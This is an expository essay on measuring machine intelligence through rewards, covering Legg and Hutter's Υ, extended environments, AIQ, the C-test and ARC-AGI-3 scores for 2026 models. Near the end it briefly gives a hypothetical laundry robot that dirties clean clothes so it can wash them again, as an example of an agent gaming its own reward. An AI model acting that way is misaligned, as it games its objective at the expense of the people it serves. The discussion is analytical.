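In a game of two rounds, the player presses A or B in each round, and each button in each round has its own reward of 0 or 1. The four rewards allow 16 possible games. For any press, these games form pairs that differ only in the reward for that press. The player acts identically in both games of a pair until that press, which it can make only once. If all 16 games are equally likely, rewards of 0 and 1 are therefore equally likely at every press, whatever the player has seen, and every player's total reward averages 1.

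Suppose the tester includes only the four games in which each button gives the same reward in both rounds. A player that always presses A still averages a total reward of 1. One that starts with A and switches if it gets no reward averages 1.25. Learning now helps because a button's first reward predicts its second. For a test to score learners higher, it must therefore give extra weight to environments whose past helps predict their future.

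The intelligence measure Υ gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, but Hibbard questions that choice. Occam's razor is a reason to prefer short programs as answers, but in an intelligence test the programs are the questions, and longer ones tend to be harder. Under Υ, a lucky first move in a simple environment can count for more than skilful play in a difficult one. However, the weights can't keep rising with complexity, because they must have a finite sum over infinitely many environments.

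Hibbard suggests writing the environments as programs in an ordinary programming language, with a minimum and maximum length. Actions and observations would be numbers, so that similar situations would usually have similar results, as in the physical world. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that nobody knows where to set the minimum and that weak agents need simple environments. Both remedies make the test more useful by adding assumptions about what the world is like.

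### Separate weights for goals and worlds

Υ uses one weight for the world an agent acts in and the goal it has there. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a measure that separates them. In simplified form, with the letters changed, it is

Σ_m Σ_g p(m) · q(g | m) · V(π, m, g)

Here p(m) is the weight of world m, q(g | m) is the weight of goal g in that world, and V(π, m, g) is how well agent π achieves the goal there. A goal's weight can depend on the world because many goals, such as guessing coin tosses correctly, make sense only in some worlds.

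Genewein and colleagues keep a single prior over environments. Each environment combines a reward function with dynamics, which are the rules for how the world changes and what the agent perceives. This prior gives more weight to goals that are easy to state in terms of things the world already contains.

The two approaches can express the same things, because any prior over pairs of worlds and goals gives each world a total weight and divides that weight among the goals. But Goertzel's form lets the tester change the goals without changing the worlds, which affects how much the score depends on learning from reward.

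The two players in the earlier example know that each coin lands heads nine times in ten. Suppose now that a win earns 1 and a loss earns nothing. If "right guesses win" and "wrong guesses win" have equal weight, the player that ignores its rewards averages 0.50, and the one that uses them averages 0.90 once it knows the rule. If "right guesses win" has a weight of 0.95, the averages are 0.86 and 0.90. The change in weights reduces the advantage of learning the goal from 0.40 to 0.04, although the players are the same.

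The best choice of weights depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to know whether an agent can take on any task should spread the weight over many goals, including opposite ones, while one who wants an agent for known purposes should favour goals that people have. Genewein and colleagues mention restricting the tasks to those of present or future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees, so they also suggest a softer version that only changes the probabilities. Alexander and Hutter see the dependence on the reference machine as a possible advantage. For example, if chess-related environments have the shortest programs, Υ measures chess intelligence.

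Separate weights make these choices visible, which is a good reason to use them in a test, but using them doesn't determine what the weights should be.

### Environments that simulate the agent

In all these measures, rewards depend only on what the agent does. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, let them depend on what it would do. An extended environment receives the agent itself as an input, along with the history:

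next percept = μ(π, history)

An extended environment can run a copy of the agent on an invented history and base the real agent's reward on the copy's action. The measure Υ_ext has the same form as Υ but includes all suitable extended environments.

Extended environments, which can simulate the agent, allow rewards to express goals that ordinary rewards cannot, such as Alice's wish about which button Bob would press in a room he never enters. Alexander and colleagues compare two agents. The first always takes action a. The second also takes a, except after one history in which it has already taken b. That history never occurs, so the two agents behave identically in every ordinary environment and have the same Υ. An extended environment can simulate how each agent would act after that history, and give the first a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0.

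Learning from rewards can lower an agent's score. In an environment called Tempting Button, a button appears on a quarter of the turns, and the agent earns 1 for pressing it and loses 1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns, the agent loses 1 if it would have pressed a button had there been one, and earns 1 otherwise. An agent that presses every button averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, and one that never does averages 0.5.

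Alexander and colleagues ran four standard reinforcement-learning algorithms in this environment for 100,000 steps.

| Agent | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| DQN | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| PPO | −0.242 |

All four agents did worse than an agent that presses half the buttons at random, which would average 0. The rewards for pressing are accurate, but they encourage a habit that loses more reward on the turns without a button than pressing gains. The history contains no evidence of this connection, so an agent would have to consider its own hypothetical behaviour to find it.

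Another environment rewards agents for ignoring rewards. It keeps a copy of the agent and shows it the same history with every reward changed to 0. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it does what the copy would do, and -1 otherwise. An agent that never uses its rewards gets 1 every time. An agent that has to learn from its rewards to ignore them has a harder task, because its copy sees only rewards of 0 and can't learn the rule from them.

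Alexander and colleagues found a simple change that helps learners in this environment. The modified agent first checks whether it would have taken every action in its history. If so, it acts as before. If not, it repeats its first action forever. The agent's real history always passes this check, so its behaviour in ordinary environments stays the same. But the copy sees rewards of 0 alongside actions that the agent took because of its real rewards. Before long the copy finds an action it would not have taken, and starts repeating the first action. From then on, the environment rewards the agent for repeating its first action, which a learner can easily discover.

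To test the change in a more demanding setting, they combined this environment with the pole-balancing task Cart Pole. In ten runs of 10,000 episodes each, the modified versions of DQN and PPO did significantly better than the originals. Whether the change raises Υ_ext overall depends on the reference machine, because another environment could punish agents for freezing.

Rewards can also depend on how an agent learns. One environment runs a copy of the agent with half its learning rate (step size) and gives the agent a reward of 1 when it acts as the slower copy would. To set this up, the tester needs access to the agent's program, where the learning rate is a setting. The formal definition of Υ_ext does not allow this, because it requires an environment to respond identically to any two programs that choose the same action after every history. A learner and a complete table of its responses,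 including those to impossible histories, therefore still get the same score.

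## What reward-based intelligence tests measure

An agent can score low on a reward-based test because it is bad at the task or because it took a long time to find out what the task was. Legg and Hutter inherited this problem when they adopted rewards from animal testing.

Two players of the coin game can have the same total for these two different reasons. Suppose the coins show two heads 81 per cent of the time, one head 18 per cent and no heads 1 per cent. The first player needs 25 rounds to work out that correct predictions win money. Until then it guesses at random and wins a third of the time, and afterwards it always guesses "two". The second player understands the game and knows the coins from the start, but it guesses each number as often as that number comes up. Over 100 rounds their expected wins are

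first player: 25 × 1/3 + 75 × 0.81 = 69

second player: 100 × (0.81² + 0.18² + 0.01²) = 69

A second session of 100 rounds with the same coins would distinguish the two players, because the first would now win about 81 rounds and the second still only 69.

Legg and Hutter also distinguish between static and dynamic tests. Most standard intelligence tests, such as the Stanford-Binet, are static. They set one-off problems that measure what a person already knows and can do, so someone who learns quickly but had little schooling may do badly. In a dynamic test, the tester sets a series of problems and gives feedback after each one, and the person has to adapt. Such tests are expensive to run with people and open to bias from the tester, but a program can replace the tester when the subject is a machine. Υ is dynamic because rewards arrive throughout the interaction, but the final score uses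 only their sum.

### Totals and learning curves

The sum of an agent's rewards doesn't show how those rewards change over time. Legg and Hutter's steady agent earns 0.9 at every step, while their explorer averages 0.2 for 80 steps and then earns 1.0.

| Steps | Total of the steady agent | Total of the explorer |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 72 | 16 |
| 100 | 90 | 36 |
| 640 | 576 | 576 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 936 |

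After step 80, the explorer's total at step t is 16 + (t − 80), or t − 64, while the steady agent's is 0.9t. The totals are equal at step 640. A tester who stops earlier ranks the steady agent first, and one who stops later ranks the explorer first.

With discounting, choosing the discount factor γ involves the same decision. If values are rescaled so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1, the explorer's value is 0.2 + 0.8γ⁸⁰. This exceeds 0.9 only if γ is above about 0.9983, which corresponds to looking about 600 steps ahead. If γ is 0.95, the explorer's value is 0.21.

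A learning curve plots the reward at each step instead of adding the rewards up, so it requires no such decision. The steady agent's curve is flat at 0.9, and the explorer's jumps from 0.2 to 1.0 at step 80. A third agent that earned 0.36 at every step would have the same total as the explorer after 100 steps, but its flat curve would give no reason to expect improvement.

A rising curve does not prove learning. A program with the best action built in, written to waste its first 80 steps, would produce exactly the explorer's curve. The tester can distinguish the two by changing which action is rewarded. Rewards would then fall for both, but only a learner's would recover. A flat curve does not rule out learning either, since rats can learn parts of a maze before any food gives them a reason to show it.

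Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) point out in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that if a test scored improvement directly, the winner would be the agent that best hid its skill in the early trials. They also think that scoring the average over all trials penalizes exploration so heavily that an agent may play too carefully to learn much, and the tester then underestimates the agent.

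Their solution splits the test into an unscored learning phase and a scored evaluation phase. The agent has a fixed amount of time and decides when to switch, but it can't switch back. The environment restarts at the switch, because otherwise an agent could switch just before a success it saw coming and then stop. The score is the average reward over the episodes the agent completes after switching, and an agent that never switches gets zero.

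If each step in Legg and Hutter's example counts as an episode, the explorer now scores 1.0 and the steady agent 0.9, whether the budget is 100 steps or 1,000. But an agent that needed two steps to find the best action would also score 1.0, and so would an agent with that action built in. Schaul and colleagues want this, because it puts programs that reason without learning on the same scale as programs that learn by trial and error. The two-phase score is a good measure of the performance an agent can reach within a budget, but it doesn't measure how much the agent learned along the way.

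### Algorithmic IQ

No program can compute Υ, but a tester can estimate something close to it by sampling. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test of this kind and called it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They choose bits at random until they have a complete program, run the program as an environment, and record the agent's reward. After N programs, the estimate is

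AIQ(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ V̂(π, pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the i-th program and V̂ is the reward that agent π earned in one run of it. The weights in Υ have disappeared from the formula because the sampling supplies them. Any particular program of 10 bits turns up 1,024 times as often as any particular program of 20 bits.

The programs are in BF, a language with eight one-symbol instructions, to which Legg and Veness added a ninth that writes a random symbol. In each round, the program reads the agent's recent actions, then writes a reward followed by an observation. The test scales the reward to between −100 and 100. Some programs would run forever, so Legg and Veness discard any that needs more than 1,000 computing steps in a round.

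One bit of each program determines whether the rewards are reversed, and the test runs every program with both settings of that bit. An agent that ignores its rewards therefore averages zero, as it does on Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machines. A score clearly above zero is evidence that rewards affect what the agent does, although a memorised policy that responds to rewards could also score that high.

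Legg and Veness also had to replace Υ's condition that no environment's total reward exceeds 1, since nobody can tell in general whether a program meets it. They used episodes of fixed length and counted all rounds equally. They decided against discounting, the obvious substitute, because it gives the least weight to the late rounds, when the agent has probably learned the most.

They tested six kinds of agent. For episodes of 100,000 rounds, the ranking was as follows.

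| Rank | Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures |
| 2 | HLQ(λ) | As Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| 3 | Q(λ) | As Q(0), but each reward also corrects the estimates for earlier steps |
| 4 | Q(0) | Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of future reward for each action in each situation |
| 5 | Freq | Keeps the average reward of each action and ignores observations |
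| 6 | Random | Acts at random |

This is the order that Legg and Veness expected. In shorter episodes all the learners scored lower, and their order stayed the same except that MC-AIXI's rank changed. MC-AIXI takes a long time to learn its model of the world, and attempts to make it score as well in short episodes failed. Its rank therefore depends on when the tester stops, as with the hypothetical explorer in Legg and Hutter's example.

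Running the test at several lengths also gives back part of the learning curve. If an agent averages A₁ over episodes of N₁ rounds and A₂ over longer episodes of N₂ rounds, and has the same settings in both, its average in the additional rounds is

(N₂A₂ − N₁A₁) / (N₂ − N₁)

The explorer's average reward per step is 0.36 over 100 steps and 0.936 over 1,000. The formula gives (936 − 36) / 900 = 1.0, the reward per step that the explorer receives once it has finished exploring.

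Legg and Veness then varied MC-AIXI in episodes of 50,000 rounds. Simulating more futures per decision consistently raised its score. Letting its model use more of the recent history also helped up to a depth of about eight, then seemed to stop helping, but they suspect that a larger model might do better in longer episodes. If so, the scores levelled off because the larger model had too little time to learn.

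The main doubt about AIQ is that it depends on BF. Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, swapped the order of reward and observation, and raised the computing limit, and the results were qualitatively the same. They are somewhat encouraged that BF was the first and only reference machine they tried. However, these are all small variations on one machine. The evidence that the test works is that it ranks six familiar agents as its designers thought it should. This shows that an approximation of Υ can behave sensibly, but it is weak evidence about agents that nobody already expects to rank in a particular order.

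The sampled environments are also rather strange. When Legg and Veness looked through them, they found that programs of fewer than five symbols were too simple to be interesting, and many of about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible. A person taking the test would have to make sense of these longer programs from numbers alone.

### People and Q-learning on the same test

In 2011 Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave people and a Q-learning program the same interactive test. Legg and Veness describe the environments as having three, six or nine states with random transitions between them. The reward and the punishment moved from state to state along a fixed random path. The testers measured an environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, a file-compression program.

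The people did no better than the program, which only keeps a table of estimates. Legg and Veness suspect that the random structure of the environments explains this, because algorithms cope well with such patterns and people do not. With nine states and four actions, for example, the table would have 36 entries. A computer updates them without error, while a person has to keep track of them in memory. People's knowledge of objects, space and other people's intentions doesn't help in a world whose connections are random.

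The result more plausibly shows that these environments leave out most of what human intelligence is good for than that a table of a few dozen numbers is as intelligent as a human. People can't draw on a lifetime's learning in an environment without any familiar structure. Whether that makes the test fairer or merely narrower depends on whether prior knowledge counts as part of intelligence.

### Sequence prediction and skill acquisition

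A test can separate finding the task from solving it by not using reward. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado did this in 1998 with the C-test, in which the subject continues a series of symbols. Given w, y, a, c, for example, the answer is e, because the series skips every second letter and the alphabet starts again after z.

The C-test has an absolute scale of difficulty. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, explains that all items at one level have the same Levin complexity, which adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time. Each item must also have only one minimal explanation, so there is a single right answer. This precision requires a lot of computation. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs. AIQ avoids this computation by sampling programs directly instead of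 calculating each environment's complexity.

The C-test has a clear task but loses generality as a result. Its subject must already know that it is supposed to continue the series, and Legg and Hutter could not assume that a dog or an arbitrary machine would understand that kind of instruction. Legg and Veness don't regard the C-test as a complete test of intelligence, because a subject that only looks at a series never has to decide what to explore. The test is also static, since the subject draws one conclusion from a few symbols and gets no chance to improve with practice.

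In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead of how skilled it is. Suppose two programs both win 90 per cent of their games, one after playing ten and the other after playing a million. A test of skill gives them equal scores, although the first learned far more efficiently. Developers can nearly always make a program more skilled by training it more, so a high score on a known task may reflect their effort more than the program's ability to learn.

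Ng treats intelligence and efficiency in learning as separate dimensions, so a system can be strong in one and weak in the other. By Ng's definition, a language model with fixed parameters that reliably solves one kind of problem is intelligent about those problems, even if it can no longer learn anything. This view is more useful for someone choosing a program for a known job. But of the two, only Chollet's measure would distinguish a learner from a memorised policy, provided that the tester knows how much experience went into each.

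Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles designed to control for that experience. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has its own rule and requires only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry.

The control eventually weakened, and puzzles that had required a solver to learn a skill on the spot came to test, at least in part, skill learned beforehand. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, describes how a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones, by the million. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC, deliberately or not. While solving a puzzle presented as plain numbers, Google's Gemini 3 referred to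 the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game allows some combination of five keys, an undo key and clicks on any cell. Nobody explains what the coloured shapes are, what the keys do or how to win. At launch, AI models were told in their prompt only that they were playing a game and that the goal was to win.

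The player learns that it has met the hidden winning condition when the level ends and the next, harder one begins. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that there is no "stated goal, or shaped reward". Without a shaped reward, the player gets no points for getting closer to winning. In Hutter's framework, the reward is 0 at every step except the last of each level.

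A temporal-difference (TD) learner that starts with all its estimates at zero would learn nothing until it won a level by accident. The first level serves as a tutorial, so the designers make it easy enough to win by accident occasionally, but random play should not solve a level more often than once in 10,000 attempts. The player is better off using what it sees to form hypotheses about how the game works, and treating whatever looks like a goal as the likely goal.

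The tester's score is a different quantity, which the player does not receive. For each level, it compares the number of actions the player took, a, with a human baseline, h:

score = (h / a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a player that takes 10 scores 100 per cent, one that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 in a five-level game.

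Actions spent on finding out how the game works count just as much as actions spent on winning it. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore adds together the two things that Legg and Hutter were sorry to see confounded, and does so on purpose, since inferring the goal is one of the abilities it is meant to test. But scoring each level separately undoes some of the damage. Suppose the baseline is ten actions on each of five levels. One player takes 40 actions on the first level, while it works out the game, and ten on each of the others. A second player takes 16 on every level. Both take 80 in all, yet their scores are

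first player: 1/15 × (10/40)² + 14/15 × 1² = 94 per cent

second player: (10/16)² = 39 per cent

The player that was slow to find the task loses very little, and the one that keeps playing inefficiently loses a lot.

The foundation set the baseline by having ten members of the public try each game and taking the median number of actions among those who finished a level. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed all of it, so the claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

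At launch, the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent. The next models covered in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* also scored below 1 per cent, but scores then rose quickly. The table combines figures from *ARC-AGI-3*, Zeng and colleagues, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's list of results, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard set-up is the one ARC Prize uses to compare all providers' models on equal terms.

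| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The last two columns differ mainly in how much the model retains between moves. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, the provider's software also keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened in the game, and use it to plan. This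 raised Sol's score on the easier public games from 13 to 95 per cent without changing its weights.

In Hutter's terms, a language model that loses part of its history between moves is a different agent from the same model with its memory intact, so the two scores don't contradict each other. The test measures the model together with the software around it, where some of the learning takes place, so "the model's score" is an incomplete description. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that trains no weights on the test games. The agent tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts. It scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard.

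People can also put their own solutions into such software. With a set-up that researchers had developed on a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and zero on another. Without it, the model scored zero on both. ARC Prize therefore keeps the games it uses for scoring private and makes them unlike the public ones. This matters because the action count covers only what happens during the test, so nobody can tell from it whether a model worked out a new game in 30 actions or had trained on hundreds of similar games.

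### How much efficiency depends on the resource

By its own measure, ARC-AGI-3 no longer separates people from the best machines. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, with its provider's software, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. Models that grasp a game's rules at all tend to use about as many actions as people do, although the organisers had expected AI to need far more exploration even when it eventually won.

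The comparison changes if one counts money. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it covered the 55 games that *ARC-AGI-3* lists for this part of the test. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each they completed. Reasoning between moves does not lower a model's score, because only actions that affect the game are counted. The answer to Chollet's question of how efficiently a system acquires a skill therefore depends on which resource the tester counts. Experience of the game is a sensible choice for a test of learning, since it corresponds to the number of percepts an agent needs before it acts well.

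ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027 according to Faisal, will measure the ability to create new ideas rather than apply known ones.

### Luck, greed and different goals

*On the universal definition of intelligence* makes a more general argument against defining intelligence by reward. Its first example is the marshmallow experiment, in which a child chooses between some marshmallows now and more later. If the tester counts rewards at every moment, a child who takes them now is ahead for as long as another child waits. If the tester counts only at the end, the child who waits wins, but the tester can't tell whether that child foresaw the larger reward or wanted the marshmallows at once and chose badly.

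The complaint about greed doesn't apply to Υ, which adds up rewards over the whole interaction and so prefers two marshmallows later to one now, provided the environment gives the same reward for each marshmallow. The complaint about luck is right about any single trial. Legg and Hutter give a more drastic example, in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note after each "yes" and keeping it after each "no". Any sensible player soon says "yes" every time, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes". A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say "no" and survive.

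Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means taking the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows, and that a test should reward this on average even if it sometimes leads to failure. Averaging over trials reduces the effect of luck. Suppose waiting is the right choice in five of ten trials, taking the reward at once is right in the other five, and a child can learn beforehand which choice is right in each trial. A child who chooses at random has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right.

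Averaging across environments deals less well with inherited habits. *On the universal definition of intelligence* argues that definitions based on success across environments are too broad, because they would include viruses that infect several species, tardigrades that survive freezing, and birds that migrate partly by instinct. This is a fair objection to calling every successful adaptation intelligent, but it is weaker against Υ. Surviving the cold does not help an organism find out which of two buttons gives a reward, and an organism that succeeds in a few natural settings would still fail in most computable ones. The objection then reduces to an old one, that a large enough set of habits could pass for intelligence.

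The most serious criticism concerns comparisons between people and machines. A program that plays a puzzle game may have been built only to score points, while a person may care more about enjoying the game and give up some points for that. If the person scores lower, the reason may be a different goal rather than less ability. Legg and Hutter assume that every agent tries to maximise its reward, which for a human subject is an assumption about motivation. A person may understand the task and be able to do it but not want to, which is a third explanation for a low score, in addition to the two Legg and Hutter took from animal testing.

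Paying people reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. ARC Prize paid people $5 for each game they completed, which gave them a reason to finish, but it offered no bonus for using fewer actions. The people who set the baseline may therefore have used more actions than they needed. A tester who wants to know how few actions people need should pay them for using fewer.

Measuring internal rewards instead would be worse. *On the universal definition of intelligence* points out that nobody can quantify what a person feels when they win, let alone convert it into the units of a program's reward. An agent judged by its own satisfaction might also score well by creating unnecessary work, like a laundry robot that dirties clean clothes so that it can wash them again.

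### What counts as performance

Defenders of reward-based tests can reply that performance is all anyone can observe. Schaul and colleagues write that an agent's intelligence can be measured only if the agent acts, because "only actions can be evaluated objectively", unlike internal processes such as awareness. They accept that some intelligence may be purely contemplative, but cannot imagine how to measure an agent that never pursues a goal.

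This is a good reason to judge agents by what they do, but it doesn't justify reducing what they do to one sum. A tester can observe the order of an agent's actions as well as its total reward, and can also observe how the agent responds when the food is moved or the payments are reversed or stopped. The two coin players who each won 69 rounds differed in their behavior from the first round onward, and anyone who recorded their guesses could tell them apart without a theory of how they worked inside.

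A tester can also observe an agent's predictions. *On the universal definition of intelligence* proposes that intelligence combines the ability to predict accurately with the ability to benefit from one's predictions. Suppose the tester asks both coin players for the probability of two heads before every toss. The second player correctly answers 81 per cent from the start but wins only 69 per cent of its rounds. It has nothing left to learn about the coins but makes poor use of what it knows, whereas its rewards alone would have suggested that it still needed practice.

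A tester can ask for forecasts only if the subject can give them, which is the difficulty that led Legg and Hutter to use rewards. Language models can give forecasts, and many also write down what they have inferred. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, reading the models' reasoning alongside their moves, to see how they arrived at their scores, which were all below 1 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's notes use its own compact notation to record the positions of objects, the function of each control and the planned order of moves, so a reader can see which rules it had worked out and when. With a rat, or a program that writes nothing down, the tester has to change the maze or the rewards and watch what happens.
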